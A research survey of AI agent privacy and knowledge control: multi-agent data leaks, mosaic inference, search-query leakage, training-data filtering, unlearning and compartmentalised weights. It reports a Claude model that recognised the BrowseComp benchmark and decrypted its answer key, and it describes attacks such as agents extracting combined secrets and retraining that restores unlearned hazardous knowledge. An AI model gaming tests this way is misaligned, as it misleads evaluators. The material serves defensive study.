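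The researchers wrote 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario has 29 private data fields, such as a patient's name, diagnosis and social security number, but the task requires only three. For each area, two experts independently judged which information was necessary. In half of the scenarios, an attacker tries to extract data. Each of five models handled every scenario twice, once as a single agent and once as a team with a coordinator and a worker. This gave 4,979 usable pairs of runs.

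El Yagoubi and colleagues counted a leak if any unnecessary private field appeared in the final answer, the messages between the agents or their shared memory. They searched for planted markers and for text in recognisable formats, such as card numbers, and used a language model to detect paraphrases. An expert who checked 100 of the detected leaks agreed with 94.

Teams of agents leaked unnecessary private data in their final answers in 27.2% of runs, compared with 43.2% for single agents. But such data appeared in messages between the teams' agents in 68.8% of runs and in their shared memory in 46.7%. In one of the researchers' audits of healthcare systems, a scheduling agent sent another agent the patient's complete medical record, then gave the user an appointment confirmation that contained no unnecessary private data.

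| Model | Leak in the final answer | Leak in messages between agents | Clean answer, but a leak inside the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 41.3% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 48.7% |

Across all five models, 41.7% of runs had a leak inside the team but a clean final answer. Since 68.9% of runs leaked somewhere, a check of final answers would miss about 61% of the runs with a leak (41.7 ÷ 68.9). El Yagoubi and colleagues describe the 41.7% as the share of violations that such a check would miss, but it is a share of all runs.

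Agents also included unnecessary private data in the arguments they sent to outside tools. This happened in 62 to 86% of cases in a smaller test with 100 scenarios per model. It is potentially more serious than sharing such data between two agents in one company, because a tool's supplier may keep what it receives.

Messages leaked in 69.3% of runs without an attack, 70.6% with a weak attack and 66.3% with a strong one, so attackers were not the main cause. The agents were mostly passing on everything they knew because it might help with the task. The overall leak rate is less certain, because only 28 to 35% of runs leaked through messages in a separate sample without attacks, which covered four common software packages for building agent teams. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the gap to attacks, but their own breakdown shows similar rates with and without them, so differences in the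 set-up are a more likely reason.

All five models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may leak less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked far less than the others, which suggests that a model's training matters a good deal. *Loose Lips* (2026), a later benchmark for agents that remember past conversations, criticises AgentLeak for measuring whether data can be extracted, even though cooperating agents may also reveal it by accident. This criticism is only partly fair, because half of AgentLeak's scenarios involve no attacker. However, AgentLeak does not track what agents reveal over many conversations.

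Common defences did little to reduce leaks inside the teams. In another set of scenarios without attacks, a filter on final answers cut leaks in those answers from 48% to 1% but left the internal leak rate at 31%. An instruction to respect privacy reduced leaks in final answers to 19%, but the internal rate fell only to 29%.

El Yagoubi and colleagues then built a filter that removed from each internal channel any field it was not supposed to carry. In 120 scenarios, internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. In most of the lost tasks, the agents legitimately needed to share the data.

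That is a small tradeoff for a large reduction, but the filter was given a list of necessary fields for each scenario. A company would have to write such lists for its own tasks, including tasks that change as the agents work. It could avoid some of this effort by having agents pass references instead of data, as FIDES does with its variables. A coordinator could then send a scheduling agent a patient's record number, and the booking tool could look up the name without either agent reading the diagnosis.

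## Inferring what was withheld: experiments on scattered clues

A scheduling agent that receives a patient's record number instead of the diagnosis may still see that the appointments are weekly, last four hours and take place in the cancer ward. The agent needs each of these details to book the room, and together they come close to revealing the diagnosis. Security officials call this the mosaic problem when harmless facts can be combined to infer classified ones. American agencies began citing it in the 1970s to refuse requests for government records. Critics objected that this reasoning would let an agency withhold almost anything, since any fact might help someone infer a secret. Operators of AI agents face the same difficulty, because they can't withhold every possible clue and still give an agent the information it needs to work.

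### A thousand servers and three clues

Suppose a company has 1,000 servers and wants to keep an agent from learning which one stores its backups. Over several unrelated tasks, the agent learns that the backup server is in Frankfurt, runs an old operating system and restarts on Sunday nights. Each of these is true of a tenth of the company's servers. If the three properties are independent, the number of servers that fit all of them is:

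1,000 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1

Now suppose a reviewer approves any disclosure that leaves at least 50 candidates. Each clue alone leaves 100, so the reviewer approves all three. But two clues together leave 10 candidates, and all three leave only the right one. The reviewer checked each clue against the full list of 1,000 instead of the shorter list the agent already had from earlier clues.

A reviewer who kept a running total of the information released would catch this. One bit halves a list, so each clue, which cuts the list to a tenth, carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If at least 50 of the 1,000 candidates must remain, the reviewer can release at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. That allows any one of the clues, but not two.

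The total is right only if the reviewer knows what the agent already knew and sees everything that anyone tells it. Three copies of an agent with separate totals could each receive one clue and combine them in a shared folder. Clues can also overlap. If every server in Frankfurt runs the old operating system, learning a server's operating system adds nothing once the agent knows it is in Frankfurt, and a reviewer who added up the bits would refuse a harmless disclosure. A company with a complete inventory could instead count the servers that match all the clues, but such a list exists for few secrets.

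Often nobody can track how much has been disclosed in total. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026), a paper on how agents profile people, gives the example of someone who posts an acceptance email from a security conference, with the personal details hidden, and calls it their first paper. Another of their posts praises the food near campus and shows their city. The conference publishes a list of accepted papers that gives the authors in order and their universities. An agent that reads all three can narrow the search for this person to first authors at universities in that city, although the person hid their name and the conference published nothing unusual.

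### Clues scattered through training data

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could piece together a fact that none of its training documents stated. The researchers were concerned that developers might delete dangerous facts from training data but leave hints in other documents. They used harmless facts as stand-ins.

In their best-known test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, training the existing model further on a narrow set of examples. Each example gave the distance or direction between a known city and a place with a name such as "City 50337". One gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. City 50337 was Paris, but none of the examples included that name. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, so none was close enough to give the location away. The researchers also added small errors to the distances so that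 the model could not match them to figures it had memorised.

The distance from a known city places the hidden city somewhere on a circle around the known one. Two circles usually cross at two points, and a third circle shows which point is right. The model saw each distance in a separate training example. It then had to name the hidden city without being shown any examples or reasoning in writing. Averaged over ten training runs and five hidden cities, it gave the right name 56% of the time.

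The four other tasks had more mixed results.

| Hidden fact | Evidence in training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How biased a coin is | Single coin flips | Low accuracy, but the researchers could tell models trained on a 70% coin from those trained on an 80% coin in 22 of 24 cases |
| Which arithmetic rule a name stands for | Single inputs and outputs | Correct definitions for most simple rules, but difficulty with more complex ones |
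| Which two of five rules produced the data | Inputs and outputs with no names attached | Poor, though better than chance |
| The values of variables that are each 0 or 1 | Whether sums of several variables were odd or even | An average of 80% probability on the correct value |

The coin task shows that a model can combine evidence from more than a hundred separate examples, because telling a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips.

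GPT-3.5 did much worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in its context instead of training it on them. It essentially failed the city, coin and odd-or-even tasks, again without being allowed to reason in writing. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them, which suggests the ability improves as models become more capable. Treutlein and colleagues still thought models of that time were unlikely to make the far more complex inferences that a real hazard would require.

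Later work found related abilities. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models trained to choose the risky option in a series of choices. When asked about themselves, some could report that they were risky, although no training example said so. Models can also generalize far too broadly. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to behave in general as if it were living in the nineteenth century.

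These follow-ups concern how a model behaves and describes itself, so they don't show how well a 2026 model could name the hidden city. For most operators, clues in the context matter more than clues in training. An agent can reason in writing, take notes and look up missing information, none of which GPT-3.5 could do in these tests.

### Answers that were each safe to give

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) studied secrets divided among several agents. In one example, one agent can match customer numbers to names, another knows what each customer bought, and a third has insurance claims. An attacking agent questions them in turn. It learns that John bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no claims for a heart condition, and it infers that he is privately checking himself for heart trouble, which none of the three agents had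 on record.

The researchers built 119 scenarios, some with a sensitive conclusion and others with a harmless one that a company might legitimately want, such as a list of duplicate claims. They gave the attacker a correct plan for which defending agents to question and in what order, so the results measure whether those agents release the clues, not whether an attacker would think to ask for them. The attacker always ran on Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model. The defending agents ran on Qwen3-32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.

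When the only defence was reasoning step by step before answering, the attacker got at least part of the secret in 69% of sensitive scenarios against Qwen, 66% against Gemini and 30% against GPT-5. Patil and colleagues then added defences. Each cell below shows the percentage of sensitive scenarios in which the attacker learned nothing of the secret, followed after the slash by the percentage of harmless scenarios that succeeded.

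| What each defending agent does | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons step by step | 31 / 69 | 34 / 66 | 71 / 64 |
| Also has a list of dangerous combinations | 36 / 76 | 34 / 67 | 76 / 64 |
| Also remembers earlier questions | 30 / 64 | 39 / 74 | 92 / 64 |
| Also estimates what the questioner knows and wants | 89 / 57 | 97 / 53 | 94 / 62 |
| Votes several times and refuses if any vote is against | 97 / 57 | 93 / 61 | 81 / 66 |
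| Votes with the other agents, any of which can refuse | 87 / 70 | 90 / 70 | 88 / 66 |

Asking agents to think about the questioner's aims protected most secrets, but with Gemini it cut the success rate of harmless requests by 13 percentage points. Voting among the agents protected nearly as many secrets without reducing harmless success. Patil and colleagues conclude that the group vote gives the best balance. If secrets protected and harmless success are averaged, the group vote was best for Gemini, but repeated voting by one agent did slightly better for Qwen, as did remembering earlier questions for GPT-5, though such small differences mean little with 119 scenarios.

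The group vote has a drawback that the percentages don't measure. To vote sensibly, the agents share the questions they have received and the answers they have given, so the insurance agent learns some of what the sales agent disclosed. The vote is meant to stop information from being combined, but it relies on letting more agents combine it. An operator could instead give the shared history to one separate reviewer, but that reviewer would then be the best target for an attacker.

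All the defences below the first row of the table also require someone to list the dangerous combinations in advance. That is feasible for a few tables of customer data, but it would be very hard for a company's email archive, because nobody knows which combinations of messages reveal something.

### An agent that works out more than its task needs

An agent can infer a secret from scattered clues even when there is no attacker. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an assistant to prepare a weekly expense report. The bank statement shows a restaurant charge, and the calendar has a matching lunch. The address book identifies the guest as a recruiter for a competitor, and the user's recent searches include "non-compete validity". The assistant concludes that the user may be looking for another job and mentions this in the report,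 which goes to the user's manager.

Qiao and colleagues wrote 1,000 cases like this. For each one, they started with a sensitive conclusion, split it into two to five fragments, and hid each fragment in a tool output that also contained something the task required. They kept a case only if no single output supported the conclusion but some combination did. An agent had to read the fragments to complete the task, so a need-to-know check on each source would have approved every source.

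Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%. The researchers combine the completion rate with the share of cases that had no disclosure, 11.4%, using the harmonic mean, which stays low unless both numbers are high:

2 × 98.0 × 11.4 ÷ (98.0 + 11.4) ≈ 20.4

Three kinds of privacy instruction raised this score by only about 3.4 points on average. If completion stayed at 98%, that would mean disclosure fell from 88.6% to roughly 86.5%. Training models on examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers worked better, raising the score by 16.2 points on a separate set of cases, compared with 5.0 for instructions.

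Each artificial case was designed to contain a secret, so the 88.6% figure doesn't measure how often ordinary expense reports reveal one. It does suggest that these models were poor at judging when to leave out a conclusion they had reached.

An agent could reach a sensitive conclusion and still leave it out of its answer. When four of the models reasoned in writing before answering, the sensitive conclusion appeared in 82.4% of the reasoning texts and 81.4% of the final answers. Better training may keep the conclusion out of the manager's report, but the agent would probably still have it in its context, where a prompt injection could extract it.

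### What an agent's searches give away

The strongest 2026 study of this problem looks at what outsiders can learn from an agent's web searches. A company may let an agent read its private documents and search the web in the same task. The search provider sees only the queries, but these often depend on what the agent has just read.

*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Lee's Market, a fictional company whose online traffic grew by 15% in 2020. An agent first searches twice for the company's traffic growth that year. It finds the figure in a private document, then turns to its next question and searches for something else that involves 15%. Anyone who sees all three queries can guess that the company's traffic grew by 15%.

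The researchers wrote 1,001 tasks, most of which alternate between private documents and the public web, so that an answer from one source becomes part of the next question. A second model played the observer, which saw the queries in order and tried to answer questions about the company's documents or state facts from them. A task counted as a leak if any attempt was at least partly right.

An instruction to avoid revealing private information affected models very differently. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, it reduced leaks from 34.0% of tasks to 25.5%, mainly because the model searched less, not because it worded its searches more carefully. Gurung and colleagues then trained the same model in two ways, one that rewarded only progress on the task and one that also penalised leaks.

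| Version of Qwen3-4B | Tasks solved | Tasks with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| Trained for the task only | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| Trained for the task and privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% |
| The same, with a privacy instruction | 57.4% | 5.1% |
| The same privacy training, with all names removed from searches | 52.6% | 1.1% |

Training the model only for the task made leaks more common, partly because it learned to search more, going from 3.8 to 7.4 queries per task. A developer who measures only task success would see the trained model as an improvement.

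The privacy penalty deals directly with the mistake the reviewer made in the server example. A small classifier estimates *P*, the probability that a set of queries leaks something. Each new round of searches incurs a penalty if it leaks by itself, and another if it adds to what earlier rounds have revealed:

penalty for combining = max(0, *P*(earlier and new queries) − max(*P*(earlier queries), 0.5))

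Suppose the earlier queries score 0.4, the new ones score 0.2 alone, and all of them together score 0.9. Neither set is suspicious on its own, but together they receive a penalty of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The training uses whichever of the two penalties is larger. When the researchers removed either one, leaks increased.

The trained model protected privacy by wording its queries more vaguely, even though it made more of them than the original model (5.1 per task). It named the company in 16.8% of queries, compared with 42.9% for the original, and included a percentage in 5.3%, compared with 17.3%.

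A better observer detected more leaks. On 100 of the tasks, the usual observer detected leaks in 7.3% with the privacy-trained model, while Claude Opus 4.7 detected them in 14.3%. With the original model, the rates were 38.3% and 52.0%, so the training still helped a great deal. But any such percentage depends on the observer, and an operator can't know how good a future observer will be.

The researchers tested only three fictional companies and trained models of at most 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They describe their observer as close to a worst case because it saw every query in a task. But a real search provider could see more by collecting a company's queries over months and combining them across tasks.

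### Recognising a test from its questions

Sometimes operators withhold the purpose of the task. Developers usually don't tell a model that it is taking a test, and they don't give it the answers. BrowseComp uses 1,266 questions to test how well agents find obscure facts on the web. Its answer key is public but encrypted, so that agents will not come across the answers by accident. Anthropic reports that a Claude model worked out which benchmark it was taking and then decrypted the answer key.

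The main clue was probably the style of the questions. A BrowseComp question lists several unrelated conditions that only one obscure fact satisfies, whereas people who want information usually ask about one thing and often mention why. A model that has read about such tests in training could recognise the pattern and search for the benchmark's name, much as OpenAI's agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to their benchmark. If so, the model inferred from the questions that answers existed, even though the developers had hidden them.

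Claude Opus 4.6 rarely recognised the test and decrypted the key. After it took the test as a team of agents, an improved check for cheating found 11 questions, or 0.9% of the total, that the model had solved in unintended ways. For the best run by a single agent, the check found 3 cases that an earlier version had missed. These counts include every kind of unintended solution, such as finding a leaked answer on a web page, so the model must have decrypted the key in fewer cases than that.

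Anthropic blocked the pages that had leaked answers and gave the team the 11 questions again. The team answered 8 of them correctly without the leaks, and its overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%, so the original test result was still nearly right. The finding is less reassuring for an operator trying to keep something secret, because the agent reached withheld material even on questions it could answer another way.

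Search agents come across signs of a test much more often than they find the answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied an agent answering six sets of medical questions. On one set of 2,450 difficult questions, its search results included test-related sites for 41%, but it opened a page with both the question and the answer for only 0.9%. The 41% includes ordinary visits to sites such as GitHub that happen to host test data, so the agent was not necessarily looking for the answers each time. On an older and more widely copied set, the agent reached the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions.

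Once this agent had found an answer, it usually dropped its own reasoning and adopted the answer. Wang and colleagues recommend running tests in isolated sandboxes, keeping some questions private and recording every search. Blocking known pages, as Anthropic did, helps only with leaks that someone has already found.

### Which defences have evidence behind them

The defences that are easiest to apply have the weakest evidence. Telling agents to protect privacy barely changed the results in Qiao and colleagues' experiments and had inconsistent effects in Gurung and colleagues'. Marking material as confidential may not help either. *PrivacyPeek* (2026), a benchmark of what agents acquire as well as what they disclose, has 44 cases in which the sensitive text carries an explicit warning, such as a banner reserving it for one role. Agents using three of the ten models leaked less than usual in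 these cases, but those using the other seven had higher exposure than usual on at least one measure. The sample is too small to show that warnings cause leaks, but it gives no reason to rely on warnings.

Tracking what an agent has already disclosed has better support, but how well it works depends on what does the tracking. In the experiments by Patil and colleagues, remembering earlier questions raised GPT-5's protection from 76% to 92% but made no clear difference to the other two models. Each defending agent could see only the questions it had received, the same weakness that separate totals had in the server example. The privacy training by Gurung and colleagues scored queries in combination and reduced leaks from 34.0% to 6.5%.

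A fixed limit on the total an agent may learn is harder to assess. None of these experiments tests one, and the "elastic" permission budgets that Parkinson and colleagues propose limit access by price, not by what the agent could infer. For structured information such as a server inventory, an ordinary program could count the remaining candidates exactly and refuse to answer once too few were left. If the program refused only when the true answer would narrow the list too far, the agent could infer from a refusal that it was close, so it would be safer for the program to decide whether to refuse before looking at the answer.

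Splitting a task among agents gives little protection if one party can question them all. The secrets in Patil and colleagues' scenarios were already split, and without further defences two of the three models leaked most of them. Splitting also loses its value when agents talk freely. *Got a Secret?* (2026), a study of agents in lasting online communities, found that an agent was about eight times as likely to disclose sensitive information in a thread where it had already seen a disclosure.

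A split should work better when each agent passes on only a result. For the expense report, one agent could match the restaurant charge to the calendar and pass on only that it was a business lunch and what it cost. The agent writing the report would never see the guest's employer or the search history. Qiao and colleagues studied single agents, so their results do not show how much this would help. Someone would also still have to decide which results to pass on.

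The most encouraging evidence is for making details coarser. In the server example, if each clue narrowed the list threefold instead of tenfold, all three together would leave about 37 candidates. The privacy-trained model in *MosaicLeaks* did something similar when it left company names and exact percentages out of its searches, and it solved almost as many tasks as the model trained for success alone. Removing every name lowered the success rate by another 5.5 percentage points. These results concern what an agent tells outsiders. Giving the agent itself vaguer information could lower success more, because an agent repairing a database connection needs the exact address.

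False details are a riskier version of the same idea. *Illusion* (2026) proposes disguising a team of agents so that an observer cannot tell which agents send messages to which. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, the disguise changed the team's outputs by at most about 0.02, within the researchers' limit of 0.05. So false signals aimed at outsiders need not disrupt the work, but an agent may act on false facts that it is given. A repair agent with an invented server address would fail, and might then look for the real one. Models may also learn to discount decoys. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), a paper on what models infer from their training data, cites experiments in which models absorbed more from sources that later training had shown to be reliable than from unreliable ones.

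All of these methods require estimating what the agent already knows, which is easy to underestimate. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested several agents without search tools on questions from existing search benchmarks, so their answers came from their weights. The best result was 44.5%, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts was correct. On new questions about recent facts, agents with search scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp. An agent probably can't recall an operator's private server names this way, but much of what connects one clue to another is general knowledge that it already has.

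## Removing hazardous knowledge from the model: filtered training data

Developers can try to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model's weights by removing material from its training data. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it without the developer's supervision. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained with that material left in solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, while the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%.

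### Why so much hacking ability remained

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes a test in which the agent receives a program's source code, a compiled copy and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. The agent has three attempts to make the program run code of the agent's choosing. Moonshot noticed this ability growing steadily during the later stages of training and traced it to two sources. One was security-related text in the general data used for mid-training, a stage that follows pretraining. The other was security exercises in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

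Allowing three attempts makes the effect of the cuts look smaller. If all tasks are equally hard and the attempts are independent, the chance of success on a single attempt is:

1 − ∛(1 − score)

That gives single-attempt success rates of about 54% without the cuts, 43% for the released model and 13% for its predecessor, K3. By this measure, the cuts removed roughly a fifth of the successes, but the released model still succeeded more than three times as often as K3.

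One likely reason is that Moonshot made the cuts late. Its Kimi blog describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, so whatever K3 had learned about security during pretraining was probably still in the weights. The filter may also have missed some material.

General programming skill is another likely reason. To exploit a flaw, an agent has to read unfamiliar code, work out how data moves through it, run experiments and fix its own mistakes, as it does when repairing a program. The test supplies the source code and a hint, so the agent needs to remember less about particular flaws.

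Moonshot's other scores only partly support this explanation. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (Park, 2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, compares the two models on Moonshot's internal tests. The score for long programming tasks rose only from 55.95 to 61.2, which doesn't obviously account for a 48-point rise in exploiting flaws. But the score for running business operations rose from 8.9 to 37.0, so a large jump can happen outside security too. A model can go from failing most tasks with many steps to completing most of them by making somewhat fewer mistakes at each step.

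Programming skill therefore probably explains a good part of what remained, but how much is unknown. Moonshot could find out by also removing security material from pretraining. If the score stayed near 81%, programming skill would be the main explanation, and if it fell towards 33%, the main explanation would be security knowledge learned in pretraining.

The cuts also did little to limit what attackers can get. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7% on the same test, so attackers could get much of the missing ability by downloading that model. Judging by Moonshot's previous model, K3, refusals add little protection. According to NIST, British and American government testers found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

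Moonshot said it aimed only to keep open weights from extending the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is broadly consistent with that. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matched Claude Mythos 5, released in June, on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest one. AISI had estimated in July that open models trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, and it judges that the gap has broadly held.

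A standard set relative to closed models becomes looser as those models improve. A developer could meet it with every release while the models that anyone can download kept getting better at hacking.

### How a filter works, step by step

Moonshot has published little about how it chose what to remove. The most detailed account of filtering is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which concerns biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and compared those trained on filtered text with those trained on unfiltered text. They used WMDP-Bio as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. This is a public set of questions that experts designed to be related to biological threats but harmless in themselves. The full filter in *Deep Ignorance* works as follows.

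1. A language model reads 24,453 scientific documents about the target subject and lists their characteristic terms.
2. A simple program searches every training document for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of them stay in the training data without further review.
3. A classifier, a small model trained on 198,184 labelled examples, reads each remaining document and estimates the probability that it belongs to the target subject.
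4. The filter removes documents above a chosen probability and keeps the rest.
5. The developer trains the new model on what is left, repeating a little of it so that the total amount of text matches the unfiltered version.

The search for terms takes little computing power, and it cleared about 92% of the documents. The classifier ran only on the rest, so it used less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

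The search and the classifier make different mistakes. The search alone would remove a guide to hospital hygiene that contains several listed terms but nothing dangerous, while a good classifier would keep it. But a classifier can also keep a document that it should have removed. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much. Their strong filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the search flagged, which was 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a final training stage. Their weak filter used the classifier only in the final training stage, where it removed 4.96% of documents.

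### What the filtered models knew

Multiple-choice scores can overstate what a model knows. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on WMDP-Bio, where random guessing would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. They also used 1,076 questions in a harder format, in which the model never sees the possible answers side by side.

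The filtered models did no better than chance in the harder format. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but better than chance. They showed no apparent loss on tests of common sense, reading and knowledge outside biology. These results are reassuring for most users, but they are weaker evidence of how the filter would affect people who need a model for ordinary biology.

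The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on the documents that had defined the filter. They went through the documents twice, for a total of 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The filtered models still contained much less of the knowledge than the unfiltered one. In earlier studies, safeguards added after training had typically failed within several hundred steps of further training.

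This resistance is strong compared with the alternatives, but it is not strong in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors and used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training. Anyone able to run it could run it for longer at little extra cost. O'Brien and colleagues think that good documents would be harder to obtain than computing power, since WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to produce. A government could afford that, though a small group might not be able to.

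The team also tried adding false documents about the target subject, hoping that a misinformed model would be even harder to retrain. This did not work and often raised the model's scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents drew the model's attention to biology in general, which helped it guess. The documents may also have been too inconsistent to teach it any coherent false belief.

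O'Brien and colleagues used a small model, with 6.9 billion weights, and did not train it to match the best models of that size. There is some evidence that filtering works better on larger models. Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) uses medical knowledge as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. Filtering left the paper's largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The effect was weaker in smaller models.

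Nobody has shown that this trend continues up to models like K3.1 Pro, which is more than a thousand times larger. It may not hold for other kinds of model either, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls this an open question for models trained on biological sequences. The developers of two such models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, have already left out large sets of viral data. The study trains protein models of several sizes with different amounts of filtering, then measures how much computing power it takes to restore what each has lost. This measure of protection is useful because an operator or regulator can compare it with the computing power a likely attacker could obtain.

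### Anthropic's filter and the difference between facts and skills

Anthropic ran a similar experiment in 2025, aimed at information about chemical, biological and other weapons capable of mass casualties. Chen, Tucker and colleagues describe it in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. A classifier scored the pretraining documents, and the team removed those it judged harmful and trained a new model from scratch. Accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed this share of what the model knew beyond guessing:

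(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

Filtering did not noticeably reduce the model's abilities in areas such as programming and mathematics. It reduced hazardous knowledge less than in *Deep Ignorance*, where the filtered models scored at chance level in one test format, but the two teams used different tests and Anthropic's unfiltered model knew fairly little about the hazardous topics. Anthropic also has less need for a strong filter, because it keeps its models' weights private and can monitor what users ask.

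These biology results look much better than Moonshot's, probably because of the subject as much as the method. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in only a small share of documents. It has worked poorly for general tendencies such as rude or toxic language, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere. Hacking seems to fall between the two. Details of a particular flaw are precise facts, but the skill of finding flaws comes from ordinary programming data, which no developer of a coding model would remove.

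Most developers have published less about filtering than either team. O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading companies mentioned filtering in 2025 without explaining what they removed or how they checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual content, but leaves filters for individual harms to future models. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) calls removing dangerous abilities through data selection an active research question and not yet an established solution.

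### Unlearning, and how quickly knowledge returns

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so researchers have also tried unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model that is already trained. One well-known method, circuit breaking, trains the model to scramble its internal activity when it reads hazardous text and to process harmless text as before. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions, as long as nobody altered the model afterwards.

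Circuit breaking soon stopped working when the researchers trained the models further on ordinary encyclopedia text with nothing hazardous in it. A company that adapts an open model to its own documents could undo circuit breaking by accident in the same way. The filtered models' scores did not change after this training.

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki et al., 2024) also found that training one unlearned model on ten unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous ability. Ten examples are far too few to teach a subject, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

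Deeb and Roger tested this more carefully in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They retrained a model on some of the facts it had supposedly forgotten. They chose the facts so that knowing some would not help anyone guess the others. The model nevertheless recovered 88% of its original accuracy on the facts left out of retraining. If unlearning had erased those facts, retraining on the others should not have improved the model's accuracy on them.

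Unlearning is thus more like blocking access to knowledge than erasing it. It can still be worthwhile on a closed model, where users cannot change the weights. Unlike filtered models, models treated with circuit breaking also struggled to use hazardous information that someone gave them. Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave the best results overall.

### Compartments inside one model

Filtering removes the same knowledge for every user, including those who need it. An agent that helps design vaccines needs virology, for example, while one that repairs software builds does not. The simplest remedy is to offer two models, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* suggests a filtered version for the public and a full version for trusted users. The developer could make the full version by training the filtered one on the missing material instead of starting from scratch.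 This would be reasonably cheap for the developer but still quite expensive for an attacker.

Gradient routing aims to produce two versions of a model from a single training run, one with the hazardous knowledge and one without. During training, each example changes the model's weights. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues reserve some of the weights for a chosen subject and let examples on that subject change only those weights. The developer can delete the reserved weights before public release and keep them in a copy for approved users. The method worked even when the researchers had labelled only some of the relevant examples. Once the reserved weights had begun to handle a subject, the model tended to store what it learned from unlabelled examples on it there too.

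That property matters because every filter misses some of what it should remove. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues tested an improved version, selective gradient masking, by training small models on Wikipedia with biology as the subject to remove. When some of the labels were wrong, their method removed more biology than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge. Restoring the biology took seven times as many training steps as it did after a common unlearning method. The largest model had about 254 million weights, a tiny fraction of the number in models companies now release, so the result supports the idea but doesn't show that it would work in a commercial model.

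Another approach adds the sensitive knowledge separately. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman et al., 2025) trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, on each restricted body of documents. The server loads an adapter only for users with permission to see those documents. In tests on public datasets, a model's answers on a subject depended on whether it had the right adapter. These adapters resemble the compartments of classified work. If a user has access to several compartments, the server must either merge their adapters, which can reduce accuracy, or use one trained on the combined documents. Ten compartments have 1,023 possible combinations, so a developer could hardly train an adapter for each.

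*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) leaves hazardous knowledge in the model. Training teaches the model to answer hazardous questions only when its reply starts with a special marker, and to refuse otherwise. The software that runs the model writes the marker. A user who pastes it into a request still gets a refusal, because the marker is not at the start of the reply. Instructions planted in a web page should fail for the same reason.

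These methods differ most in what happens when an outsider gets hold of the weights.

| Method | How an approved user gets the knowledge | What someone holding the public weights can do |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | From a second model | Retrain the model on suitable documents |
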